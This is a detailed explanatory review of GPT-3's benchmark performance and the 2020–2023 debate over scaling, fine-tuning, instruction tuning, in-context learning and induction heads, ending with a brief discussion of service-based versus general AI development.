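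The table omits two of GPT-3's best-known records because the previous holders, Turing-NLG and GPT-2, were also general language models. On LAMBADA, the test of guessing a passage's last word, GPT-3 scored 86.4% with examples in its prompt, compared with Turing-NLG's 68.0%. On Penn Treebank, a collection of text that predates the modern internet, it reached a perplexity of 20.5, down from GPT-2's 35.8. These results are evidence that GPT-3 was better than earlier general models, but they don't compare it with specialised systems. The examples in the prompt, as well as GPT-3's size, contributed to the LAMBADA record. Once it had examples of the answer format, the version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters scored 78.1%, beating Turing-NLG with less than a sixth of the parameters.

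### Recalling facts and completing text

GPT-3 did best when the answer was a widely known fact, or when the task was to finish a text sensibly. Both are close to what a model does in pretraining. In StoryCloze and HellaSwag, the model chooses the ending that fits. In COPA, a similar task from SuperGLUE, it chooses the likelier cause or effect of an event. GPT-3 scored 92.0% on COPA, second only to a fine-tuned T5 with 94.8%.

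People still did much better than GPT-3 on some of these tests. They scored 95.6% on HellaSwag, whose makers selected wrong endings to mislead language models, and 94.0% on Winogrande. GPT-3 scored below 80% on both.

Its results on factual questions varied more, and the effect of adding examples differed from one benchmark to another:

| Benchmark | No examples | One example | 64 examples | Best fine-tuned system without document search |
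|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 60.5 |
| WebQuestions | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 44.7 |
| Natural Questions | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 36.6 |

A few dozen examples contain few facts, so most of the 27-point rise on WebQuestions must come from something else. Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions, or the expected style of answer, were unlike GPT-3's training text and that the model used the examples to adapt. A correct answer in an unexpected form gets no credit, so a model could score badly without examples even if it had learned many of the answers.

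*A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) found a more extreme case of the same effect when it tested the original GPT-3 on judging the opinions expressed in restaurant reviews. Without examples, only 13% of GPT-3's answers were in a form the researchers could interpret, and it scored 10. With three examples, they could interpret every answer, and it scored 99.

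On Natural Questions, GPT-3 had problems beyond form. Brown and colleagues thought that the detailed questions about Wikipedia might be testing the limits of what it could store. RAG had an advantage here because it could consult Wikipedia. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) describes how RAG's developers split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 100-word passages and computed a list of numbers to represent each one. For each question, software finds the passages with the most relevant lists, and a language model writes an answer based on them. The developers trained the system on questions paired with answers. WebQuestions has a small training set, so for that test they started from the version they had already trained on Natural Questions.

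Specialised systems of this kind kept improving. In July 2020, *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering* introduced Fusion-in-Decoder, a fine-tuned T5 that combines evidence from as many as 100 passages. *From Retrieval to Generation* (2025) lists scores of 46.7% and 50.1% on Natural Questions for two versions of Fusion-in-Decoder. The same comparison includes a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters, a twenty-fifth of GPT-3's size, that scored 57.4% on Natural Questions and 53.6% on WebQuestions using both retrieved passages and model-generated text. The paper's TriviaQA figures don't seem comparable with GPT-3's, because it gives RAG 56.1% where Brown and colleagues give 68.0%. The two papers probably used different sets of TriviaQA questions.

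GPT-3 also did well at translating into English, which depends largely on writing good English. It beat earlier systems trained without translated sentence pairs by about 4 to 6 BLEU when translating from French, German and Romanian into English. When translating from English, it matched them in German but trailed by 5 BLEU in French and 14 in Romanian. The tokenizer may partly explain the weaker results, because OpenAI had designed it for GPT-2's training text, which was almost entirely English.

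The size of a translation gap also depends on how the scoring method splits text into words. On a second version of BLEU, GPT-3 scored 39.9 from English to French, 6 points behind the best system instead of 13.

### Comparing sentences and reading passages

GPT-3 was weakest at comparing two pieces of text. WiC, another SuperGLUE task, tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored 49.4%, about the same as random guessing, and Brown and colleagues could not find a phrasing of the question that worked well.

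In ANLI, the model has to decide whether a second statement follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing scores about 33%. All the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to that on every round. The largest version reached 40.2% on the third round, almost halfway from guessing to the best fine-tuned score, but was barely above chance on the first two. It did better on RTE, a simpler two-way version of the task in SuperGLUE, where it scored 69.0%, close to a fine-tuned BERT-Large. No smaller version was convincingly better than chance on RTE.

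This weakness doesn't seem to come from giving answers in the wrong format. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* also includes MNLI, an older benchmark with the same three options as ANLI. Every answer GPT-3 gave was in a usable form, with or without examples, yet with three examples in the prompt it scored only 34% or 35%, close to what random guessing would give.

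More parameters helped only slightly on WiC. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) describes a model with three times as many parameters as GPT-3. That model scored 58.5% when given examples in its prompt. GPT-3 had scored 55.3% on the development set, and a fine-tuned T5 scored 77.9%.

GPT-3's results on reading comprehension were more mixed. On CoQA, where the model answers in its own words, it came within three points of human performance. On QuAC, where the answer has to be a particular stretch of the text, it scored 13 points below a system based on ELMo, a 2018 model. Brown and colleagues thought differences in answer format might explain this spread.

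Some of the largest gaps in the table also reflect how much specialised systems had improved since the benchmarks were released. Given 16 examples, GPT-3 scored slightly higher on SQuAD 2.0 than the best fine-tuned system in the paper that introduced the benchmark. It also beat DROP's original fine-tuned BERT. Other research groups had since raised the records to 93.0 on SQuAD 2.0 and 89.1 on DROP, leaving GPT-3 23 points behind on SQuAD 2.0.

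Later models also closed this gap. *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?* (2023) found that models from the GPT-3.5 series, given one to three examples, performed comparably on SQuAD to fine-tuned BERT and two similar models.

### The causes Brown and colleagues suggested

The main explanation that "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" suggests for GPT-3's weak results on some tasks is that the model, unlike BERT, reads in only one direction, so it processes the first sentence of a pair without seeing the second. The paper says this could hurt on tasks that involve looking back to compare two texts, or reading a long passage carefully and then giving a very short answer. WiC, ANLI, QuAC and RACE fit that description. The paper also predicts that a two-directional model of GPT-3's size would do better than GPT-3 after fine-tuning.

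BERT's developers had found a similar disadvantage in 2018, when their left-to-right version did worse at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. But they fine-tuned both models in that experiment, whereas GPT-3 differed from its competitors in both reading direction and the use of fine-tuning, so it is unclear from its scores which difference held it back. Another plausible cause is that ordinary text rarely contains two sentences followed by a judgement of whether they use a word in the same way, so pretraining gives a model little practice at this task.

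Brown and colleagues listed other limitations that more parameters might not fix:

- Training gives every token equal weight, although some words matter much more than others.
- The model has no experience of the world beyond text. It seemed to have trouble with questions such as "If I put cheese into the fridge, will it melt?", despite its record on PIQA.
- It needs far more text than a person reads in a lifetime.
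- In longer pieces of writing it sometimes repeats itself, contradicts itself or loses the thread.
- It is expensive and inconvenient to run.

They concluded that scaling up prediction alone would probably reach a limit, and proposed adding images, learning from human judgements and reinforcement learning.

### SuperGLUE: few examples against many parameters

OpenAI's most direct comparison with a fine-tuned model was on SuperGLUE, where GPT-3 averaged 71.8 and BERT-Large 69.0. The close averages hide large differences on individual tasks:

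| Task (accuracy, %) | GPT-3, few-shot | Fine-tuned BERT-Large | Best fine-tuned system |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA: cause or effect | 92.0 | 70.6 | 94.8 |
| ReCoRD: missing name in a news story | 90.2 | 71.3 | 92.5 |
| WSC: what a pronoun refers to | 80.1 | 64.6 | 93.8 |
| MultiRC: questions with several right answers | 30.5 | 24.1 | 62.3 |
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions about a passage | 76.4 | 77.4 | 91.0 |
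| RTE: does one text imply another? | 69.0 | 71.7 | 92.5 |
| CB: is a statement true, given a passage? | 75.6 | 83.6 | 96.9 |
| WiC: same word, same meaning? | 49.4 | 69.6 | 76.1 |

GPT-3 won four of the eight tasks, including COPA by 21 points, and lost WiC by 20. A different choice of tasks could easily have reversed the overall result. Both models scored far below the best system. Systems quickly reached human level on the benchmark, SuperGLUE, according to the AI Index (2021), an annual report from Stanford University.

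BERT-Large was trained on about 125,000 labelled examples, while GPT-3 was given 32 per task, or 256 across all eight tasks. On the development set, GPT-3 outscored BERT-Large with fewer than eight examples per task. A second BERT model, trained on 630,000 labelled examples in total, outscored the first by about as much as GPT-3 improved when given eight examples per task instead of one.

OpenAI needed more than 256 labelled examples to run the test, because on six of the eight tasks it drew a new set of 32 for every question. This probably made little difference to the scores. *It's Not Just Size That Matters* (2020), which compares GPT-3 with small models fine-tuned on 32 examples per task, reports that the exact choice of examples has little effect on GPT-3's performance.

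The comparison favoured GPT-3 even more on size. GPT-3 had about 500 times as many parameters as BERT-Large, and pretraining it took almost 600 times as much compute. Its narrow lead therefore can't show that prompting is as good as fine-tuning for models of the same size.

A fairer test of the two methods compares T5, which has 11 billion parameters, with the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. Their pretraining compute was also fairly similar, at about 380 petaflop/s-days for T5 and 270 for that version of GPT-3.

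| Benchmark | GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters, few-shot | T5 with 11 billion, fine-tuned | GPT-3 with 175 billion, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 66.9 | 89.0 | 71.8 |
| Natural Questions | 21.0 | 34.5 | 29.9 |
| WebQuestions | 33.5 | 37.4 | 41.5 |
| TriviaQA | 57.5 | 50.1 | 71.2 |

The two models aren't an exact match, because they differ in design and training text, and the smaller GPT-3's SuperGLUE score comes from the development set. Fine-tuned T5 still won three of the four comparisons, and its 22-point lead on SuperGLUE is too large for the difference in test sets to explain. The exception was TriviaQA, where the smaller GPT-3 beat the standard fine-tuned T5. Making GPT-3 thirteen times larger put it ahead of T5 on WebQuestions but closed only about a quarter of the gap on SuperGLUE.

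### Tests without a specialised competitor

OpenAI also invented tasks that were unlikely to have appeared in GPT-3's training data. Apart from arithmetic, the main ones involved restoring distorted words. With 100 examples in its prompt, GPT-3 correctly removed symbols inserted between the letters of a word 67% of the time, up from 8% with no examples. It restored words whose letters had been rotated, such as "lyinevitab" for "inevitably", 38% of the time, up from 4%. It unscrambled 40% of words when the first two and last two letters were left in place, and 15% when only the first and last letters were. It almost never restored a word spelled backwards.

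These tasks are harder for a language model than they look, because it receives tokens that usually stand for whole words or large parts of them, not individual letters. Brown and colleagues took the large gains from examples as a sign that GPT-3 was learning the tasks from its prompt. Some of the gain could also have come from the examples showing GPT-3 which puzzle to solve.

GPT-3 scored 65.2% on 374 analogy questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam, when given examples in its prompt. The average applicant scored 57%, and guessing would give 20%.

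To test longer writing, OpenAI gave GPT-3 the titles and subtitles of 25 news stories, along with three other articles as examples, and had it write articles of about 200 words. Around 80 people then judged whether each article was written by a person or a machine. They were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing, compared with 86% for articles by a deliberately bad model. Results for articles of about 500 words were almost the same. Readers couldn't look anything up, and GPT-3 had no access to the facts behind the headlines, so an article could seem human-written and still be wrong about what had happened.

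No one had trained a system specifically for most of these tasks, so the results don't show how GPT-3 compared with specialised systems. They do illustrate why a general model was attractive, since OpenAI could invent a task and test GPT-3 on it without further training.

### Test questions in the training data

OpenAI tried to remove test questions from GPT-3's training data but only partly succeeded. Before training, the team searched for any run of 13 words that appeared in both the training data and a benchmark. It meant to delete each match along with 200 characters on each side, and to discard any document that this would split into more than ten pieces. However, a bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books.

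The team measured how much overlap between the benchmarks and the training data had affected GPT-3's scores, instead of retraining the model. For each benchmark, they flagged every question that shared a run of words, usually 8 to 13 words long, with the training data. Then they compared GPT-3's score on all the questions with its score on the unflagged ones. If GPT-3 had memorised answers, it should score lower on the unflagged questions.

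More than half of the questions were flagged on a quarter of the benchmarks, but most scores hardly changed. These are some of the more informative cases:

| Benchmark | Questions flagged | Score on all | Score on flagged | Score on unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 526 of 1,838 | 82.3 | 89.9 | 79.3 |
| Winograd | 164 of 273 | 88.6 | 90.2 | 86.2 |
| German to English (second version of BLEU) | 739 of 2,999 | 43.0 | 47.4 | 40.8 |
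| DROP | 8,898 of 9,536 | 36.5 | 37.0 | 29.5 |
| LAMBADA | 2,209 of 5,153 | 86.4 | 86.9 | 86.0 |
| TriviaQA | 1,390 of 7,993 | 71.2 | 70.8 | 71.3 |

Brown and colleagues marked two sets of results as doubtful, PIQA and Winograd. On PIQA's unflagged questions, GPT-3 scored 79.3%, almost the same as the 79.4% scored by the fine-tuned system it had appeared to beat. The researchers didn't test that system on the same questions, where it might also have scored lower. A version of GPT-3 about 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop, which suggests that the flagged questions were easier, though the researchers couldn't prove this. For Winograd, they found 132 of the 273 questions in the training data, in a different format. GPT-3 scored lower on the unflagged questions, which would turn its near-tie into a small loss.

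The German result also deserves some caution, because GPT-3 beat the earlier record by only 0.4 BLEU and removing flagged sentences lowered its score by about 2. But the matches the team inspected were in one language only, mostly fragments about news events, so GPT-3 had probably not memorised the translations.

The large fall in GPT-3's DROP score is weak evidence that contamination inflated the result. OpenAI found that the training data contained the passages but not the questions and answers, and the model is given the passage during the test anyway. The unflagged questions, only 7% of the total, may have been harder. LAMBADA had many real overlaps with the training data, but they made almost no difference to the score. TriviaQA, the most important of GPT-3's wins, was also unaffected.

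OpenAI dropped four Wikipedia benchmarks. It also reported no score for the Children's Book Test, which asks for a missing word in a story, because almost all of the test was in GPT-3's training data.

This method has two weaknesses. Unflagged questions may be easier or harder than flagged ones, and that difference could hide the effect of memorisation or be mistaken for it. Brown and colleagues thought it unlikely that the difference would cancel out memorisation on so many benchmarks. The search also matches only exact runs of words, so it would miss a question paraphrased on a web page. Contamination probably doesn't explain GPT-3's overall results, but a lead of three points or less on a single benchmark is too small to trust without checking for it.

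### What the scores support

In May 2020, anyone with a fixed task and a large labelled dataset would usually have got a better score by fine-tuning a smaller model. GPT-3's 21 losses are strong evidence for this, as is T5's large lead on SuperGLUE with about a tenth of GPT-3's pretraining compute. TriviaQA is GPT-3's only win that involved neither a weak competitor nor suspected contamination.

The table is much less useful to someone with only a few dozen examples, because the fine-tuned systems in it had full training sets. It does show that a single model without fine-tuning could match earlier fine-tuned systems on many different tasks. GPT-2 had fallen far short of this a year before.

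Because OpenAI hadn't fine-tuned GPT-3, the scores don't measure how good it would have been as a specialised system. Brown and colleagues called fine-tuning a promising direction and left it for later work.

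## 2020 to 2023: the dispute over what GPT-3 had shown

Readers of the GPT-3 paper mostly accepted its numbers but disagreed about what they meant. Some took them as evidence that making a model larger makes it general. Others saw a known trend continuing and expected fine-tuning to remain the better method. Researchers tested parts of both views over the next three years.

### Two readings of the same results

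The best-known enthusiastic reading of GPT-3 is *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay that the independent writer Gwern Branwen began in May 2020 and has revised since. Branwen had thought the benefits of size might be running out by about 100 billion parameters, but GPT-3 was well past that and its loss was still falling roughly as predicted. He was more struck by its ability to learn a task from a few examples, which nobody had designed it to do. He called this meta-learning, or learning to learn.

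Branwen explains this by treating a large network as a collection of smaller models that compete to predict the text. One of them might handle addition by storing a table of sums. If the training text contains few sums, a table is simpler than a general method for adding. Internet-sized text contains far too many sums for a table, so training eventually favours the general method. Branwen thinks the same happens with tasks, because the text contains so many slightly different ones that a general procedure for working out the current task predicts better than a separate procedure for each.

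He also argues that the last improvements in prediction demand the most intelligence. A program guessing at random needs 8 bits to encode each character of text. Learning how common each letter is brings this down to about 5 bits, and learning which words exist brings it to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits, a model's sentences start to make sense. Humans achieve about 0.7. The late gains look tiny. A model that always picks the right pronoun for "Janelle" beats one that guesses between "he" and "she" by less than 0.02 bits per character, yet any reader would notice a wrong pronoun.

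Branwen gives reasons to doubt this argument too. The training signal for reasoning might be so faint that a network would need more text than exists to learn to reason, or a network of that design might stop improving first. He knew of nobody who had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

Branwen writes that GPT-3 roughly halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure uses base-2 logarithms and the second uses natural logarithms. In natural logarithms, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the fall was about 25%. He projected a further fall of about 30% for a model trained with a thousand times GPT-3's compute. He presented this as a smaller step than the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but after the correction the two are about the same size.

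Branwen distinguishes a strong scaling hypothesis from a weak one. In the strong version, once researchers have a design that works at any size, training larger networks on varied data is enough to produce increasingly sophisticated behaviour. In the weak version, which he attributes to DeepMind, researchers still have to invent the right algorithm for each component of intelligence before scaling it up. GPT-3 fits the strong version but doesn't refute the weak one, because supporters of the weak version could regard a text predictor as one component among several.

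In *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*, the blogger and machine-learning practitioner nostalgebraist (2020) called GPT-3 "just a bigger GPT-2". In nostalgebraist's view, GPT-2 had already shown researchers how much a larger Transformer could do, and the new paper made the same point with larger numbers. On SuperGLUE, scores rose with one example in the prompt but stayed fairly flat as more were added, which to nostalgebraist did not look like a model learning from the examples.

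The arithmetic tests seemed especially confused to nostalgebraist. OpenAI had put 50 solved problems in the prompt. A model that already knows how to add needs only a few to recognise the task, and it is hard to see what the fiftieth adds. A model that can work out unfamiliar rules from examples would be far more remarkable, but ordinary sums can't reveal this ability. In the comments, nostalgebraist proposed testing GPT-3 on made-up versions of arithmetic.

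Despite these criticisms, nostalgebraist thought that even GPT-2 knew a great deal about language, and that fine-tuning was the best way to bring out that knowledge. In practical work, spending a few days preparing labelled data had given better results than were achievable without it.

A commenter called dxu replied that GPT-3's scores on several tasks had stayed flat through the smaller models and then jumped at the largest size, so other flat curves might rise later. nostalgebraist looked at the graphs again and saw only noise. These are some of the scores in question, from the SuperGLUE development sets, as *It's Not Just Size That Matters* lists them:

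| Parameters | BoolQ | CB | RTE | WiC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 70.3 | 67.9 | 56.3 | 51.6 |
| 6.7 billion | 70.0 | 60.7 | 49.5 | 53.1 |
| 13 billion | 70.2 | 66.1 | 60.6 | 51.1 |
| 175 billion | 77.5 | 82.1 | 72.9 | 55.3 |

Both sides were partly right. CB has fewer than 60 development questions, so a single answer moves the score by almost two points. BoolQ has more than 3,000, and a seven-point rise on that many questions is very unlikely to be due to chance. But OpenAI trained no models between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the scores can't show whether the improvement was sudden or gradual.

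In a later review of the post, nostalgebraist stood by most of the criticism but retracted the claim that the GPT-3 paper was about the least interesting Transformer paper imaginable. nostalgebraist also admitted to misjudging few-shot prompting, having assumed that "obviously" nobody would use it in practice and that OpenAI was only using it to study the model. OpenAI's release of an API, through which customers could send prompts to GPT-3, came as a complete surprise. nostalgebraist was conceding that people would want to work this way, not that prompting was more accurate than fine-tuning.

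Branwen was also wrong to doubt that many organisations would change course because of GPT-3. By May 2022, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, he described several that had built their own versions, and said that the scaling curves had still not bent. nostalgebraist had become harder to place on either side, complaining in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021) that everyone else seemed either too impressed by scaling or not impressed enough.

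### How much of it was size

Four months after GPT-3, Timo Schick and Hinrich Schütze, the researchers behind *It's Not Just Size That Matters*, matched its SuperGLUE score with a model called ALBERT that has 223 million parameters, about 785 times fewer. Their method, pattern-exploiting training, works like this:

1. Rewrite the task as a sentence with a gap, in several different wordings. For a restaurant review, the model might have to complete "It was ___" with "great" or "terrible".
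2. For each wording, fine-tune three copies of the model on 32 labelled examples.
3. Use all the copies together to label up to 20,000 more examples, and train one final model on the result.

The final model averaged 74.0 on the SuperGLUE test sets, or 75.4 with repeated rounds of training and labelling, compared with 71.8 for GPT-3. On the development sets, a version of GPT-3 closer to ALBERT's size scored 18 points lower than the final model.

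The comparison was not exact. Schick and Schütze had to draw their own 32 examples per task, and their method also learned from unlabelled examples, which GPT-3 did not have. The unlabelled examples turned out not to be the reason for the high score, since on three tasks the copies from step 2 together did slightly better than the final model. The choice of labelled examples mattered more. Across three different sets of 32, the copies' average score on those tasks ranged from 63.2 to 68.0, while GPT-3 scored 65.4. The lead over GPT-3 is therefore too small to rely on, but even a tie is striking given how much larger GPT-3 is.

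The method needed a suitable model. Replacing ALBERT with a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 model lowered the average on the same three tasks by about 20 points. Ordinary fine-tuning on 32 examples, without the gap sentences, also did badly. Each task still required its own tuned model, which could fill in short answers but not write an essay. Schick and Schütze had shown that a SuperGLUE score like GPT-3's did not require a model of that size, but they had not reproduced GPT-3's range of abilities.

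Google researchers instead fine-tuned one large model on many tasks at once. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) started from a pretrained model with 137 billion parameters. They sorted 62 existing datasets into 12 types of task and wrote about ten plain-English instructions for each dataset. To test the model on one type of task, they fine-tuned it only on the others. They called the resulting model FLAN and the method instruction tuning.

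Without any examples in its prompt, FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets and few-shot GPT-3 on 10. For these counts, the researchers used the instruction that worked best on each development set. FLAN's large wins over few-shot GPT-3 included ANLI and RTE, which test whether one text follows from another. Brown and colleagues had suspected that GPT-3 did poorly on such comparisons because it processes text in only one direction. FLAN has the same limitation, has fewer parameters and had no training on that type of task, so processing direction can't have been the main obstacle, unless a difference in pretraining text made up for it.

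Size still mattered for FLAN. When Wei and colleagues repeated the experiment with models of five sizes, instruction tuning improved results on unseen types of task only for the two largest, with 68 and 137 billion parameters. It made the models with 8 billion or fewer worse. The researchers suggest that learning the roughly 40 training tasks used up the small models' capacity. Instruction tuning also did little for tasks that already amount to continuing a text. FLAN beat the untuned model on only three of seven tests of common sense and of working out what pronouns refer to.

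OpenAI, meanwhile, was tuning GPT-3 itself. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired 40 contractors and trained in three stages:

1. The contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked several outputs for each of 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a second model to predict these rankings.
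3. Reinforcement learning adjusted the first model to produce outputs that the second model scored highly.

The contractors preferred the output of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to that of the original GPT-3 even when InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. When both had 175 billion, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% of the time if GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. A separate group of contractors, who had produced no training data, had similar preferences.

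These judgements measure how well a response served the person who asked, so they don't show that the small model held as much knowledge as the large one. InstructGPT's training lowered its scores on some benchmarks, including SQuAD and DROP, until the researchers mixed in further ordinary pretraining. The original GPT-3 mainly lacked training in answering requests, because it had been trained only to continue text.

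The InstructGPT results are also relevant to the argument over benchmarks. Of the prompts that customers had sent to OpenAI, 46% asked for a piece of writing, 11% for brainstorming and under 4% for classification. Labelled datasets would be hard to assemble for most of this work, which helps explain why prompting appealed to people who could have fine-tuned a smaller model. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on the FLAN datasets, and the contractors rated the result well below InstructGPT.

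Tuning hurt small models in the FLAN experiment but helped them enormously in the InstructGPT one. These results are compatible because InstructGPT was tested on the same kinds of prompts it was trained on, whereas Wei and colleagues tested FLAN only on types of task it had not practised. Tuning can make a small model much better at what it has practised, but in these experiments only large models carried the skill over to new types of task.

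### Whether a prompt teaches the model anything

Branwen believed that GPT-3 had learned to learn, while nostalgebraist suspected that the examples mostly indicated which task it was doing. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested this by putting wrong answers in the examples. If a prompt contains 16 film reviews, each marked "positive" or "negative" by coin toss, a system trained only on those labels could do no better than guess.

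"Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations" (2022) tested six language models, including GPT-3, on up to 26 datasets. Replacing the correct labels on the prompt's examples with random ones usually lowered scores by no more than 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice. This suggests that the models could already do tasks such as telling a good review from a bad one without being given correct examples.

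The examples still mattered in other ways. With random labels, replacing the inputs with sentences from unrelated text lowered scores by another 3 to 16 points in most setups. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label from the input, but hardly at all when the researchers instead measured how probable the input was given each label. Lists of inputs without labels, or labels without inputs, were about as useful as no examples.

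Min and colleagues conclude that the models don't learn new tasks from a prompt if learning means picking up the connection between inputs and labels, but that they do if it includes adapting to the kind of text, the possible answers and the format. There were some exceptions to the average results, such as a dataset of financial news on which random labels lowered one model's score by almost 14 points.

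Random labels contain no rule to learn, so they can't show whether a model would follow an unfamiliar rule in its prompt. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, reversed the labels instead, marking every good review "negative" and every bad one "positive". They scored the answers against the normal labels. A model that ignores the examples keeps its usual accuracy, while one that follows them perfectly drops far below the 50% expected from guessing. This test is close to the made-up arithmetic that nostalgebraist had wanted.

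The accuracy of text-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it was mostly following the reversed rule. The original GPT-3 models, even the largest, fell only to about 50%. The examples had evidently affected them, since their accuracy dropped, but not enough to make them adopt the reversed rule.

The OpenAI models are poor evidence for Jerry Wei and colleagues' claim that size explains the difference. The size of text-davinci-002 was not public, and it had received further training. The researchers also counted the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 as "small" because it behaved like the small models, which assumes what they were trying to show. Google's PaLM models are better evidence, since the three versions differ only in size. When the researchers replaced the labels with the meaningless words "foo" and "bar", the 8- and 62-billion-parameter versions did about as well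 as guessing on RTE, while the 540-billion-parameter version did much better. At least on that task, only the largest model could learn what the labels meant from the prompt.

Instruction tuning made the PaLM models better at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", but it also made them rely more on the usual meanings of words. When the examples had reversed labels, the tuned models no longer followed them often enough to bring accuracy, scored against the original labels, below 50%.

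*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) also found that labels matter, in experiments with two families of openly available models, LLaMA and Falcon. Reversing the labels usually made performance significantly worse wherever the model had previously done better than guessing. Together, the experiments suggest that a model combines what it learned in pretraining with information in the prompt, and that larger models can give the prompt more weight.

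### Induction heads

Label experiments treat the model as a closed box. Researchers at Anthropic, several of whom had worked on GPT-3, looked inside for the mechanism. Each layer of a Transformer contains several attention heads, units that pick out relevant earlier tokens and carry information forward from them. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a kind of head that continues a repeated pattern. Suppose that a travel article mentions "Lake Baringo" and, some paragraphs later, reaches the word "Lake" again. If each word is one token, this happens:

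1. As the model processes the text, a head in an early layer attaches to each token a record of the token before it. "Baringo" now carries the information that it followed "Lake".
2. At the second "Lake", a head in a later layer searches for tokens that followed "Lake" earlier in the text, and finds "Baringo".
3. That later head, the induction head, raises the probability that "Baringo" comes next.

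The procedure works for any pair of tokens, even if they never occurred together in training. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by showing a model a random sequence of tokens twice and checking which heads help it predict the repeat. The mechanism needs two layers, and they found no induction heads in models with only one.

They suggest that in large models, similar heads match items that are alike but not identical. In a prompt that lists English phrases with their French translations, such a head might respond to the resemblance between one pair and the next, even though no words repeat.

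To test how much induction heads contribute to in-context learning, the researchers followed 34 models through training. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. Early in training, every model with more than one layer improved abruptly on this measure, just as its induction heads formed. Design changes that shifted when the heads formed also shifted when the improvement occurred. In small models, switching off the heads removed much of the in-context learning.

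Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for large models is only correlational. Their measure is also much broader than few-shot performance, since a model could do well on it by predicting names that appeared earlier in a story. Literal copying can't fully explain few-shot results either, because a model that simply copied labels from similar examples would have done much worse with Min's random labels.

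Later work has extended the causal evidence to somewhat larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) switched off all the induction heads in three pretrained models as they predicted artificial sequences of tokens. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters dropped to chance. The 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance, so something else in it was also contributing. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that induction heads take longer to form when the context is longer.

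This makes it fairly certain that induction heads cause some in-context learning in ordinary language models. It is still an open question how much of that learning they explain in a model of GPT-3's size on real tasks.

### Wording and order

Few-shot scores also depend on how the tester writes the prompt. Brown and colleagues tried several wordings on WiC, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and none worked well. A commenter on nostalgebraist's post later reported that Matt Brockman had closed half the gap with a better prompt and no fine-tuning.

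Schick and Schütze measured how wording affected their own method. On MultiRC, where questions can have several right answers, their wordings gave an exact-match score of 37.9, while the wording from the GPT-3 paper gave 25.4. On RTE, GPT-3's wording scored two points higher. A user could not have known which wording to choose without testing them on labelled examples.

The order of the examples can matter just as much. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, a 2021 paper that Min and colleagues cite for the brittleness of prompting, reports that the same examples can produce near-record scores in one order and scores no better than random guessing in another.

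By contrast, the GPT-3 team had told Schick and Schütze that the choice of examples hardly mattered. That may be because the team drew new examples for each question on most SuperGLUE tasks, so the effects of good and bad examples largely averaged out. A company that uses one fixed prompt for every customer doesn't get this averaging, so its results might be much better or worse than the published score.

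A low few-shot score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. Branwen used this point to defend GPT-3, complaining that bad prompts had lowered its scores. The point also supports nostalgebraist's practical objection, because the time spent searching for a prompt could go into labelling data instead.

### Many services or one general system

The dispute mattered to people forecasting advanced AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute argued that AI would probably develop as a growing collection of services, each built for a bounded task such as translation or circuit design. Together, these services could do everything a single superintelligent agent could, including developing new services. No single system would need to have all the abilities or pursue its own goals.

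Richard Ngo, then a researcher at DeepMind, drew a related distinction in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020). In a task-based approach, developers train a system on each task they want it to do. In a generalisation-based approach, they train it on some tasks and it applies what it learned to others with little or no further training, much as humans evolved to survive in the wild but can also do mathematics. Ngo gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 as examples of the second approach. He expected that approach to matter most for jobs like running a company, where nobody could collect millions of practice attempts.

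The two approaches pose different safety problems. A developer knows roughly what a service trained on one task can do and can test it on that task, but a general model may have abilities that nobody trained for or thought to check. Olsson and colleagues add that in-context learning makes a model's behaviour after a long prompt harder to anticipate.

GPT-3 was evidence for Ngo's side, since one round of training had produced useful performance on dozens of tasks. But the evidence was limited, because all the tasks involved text, many resembled things people write online, and fine-tuned systems still did most of them better. Transferring from web pages to trivia questions is much easier than transferring to the management of a company. FLAN strengthened the case somewhat, because its developers could show that it had not been fine-tuned on the types of task on which it improved.

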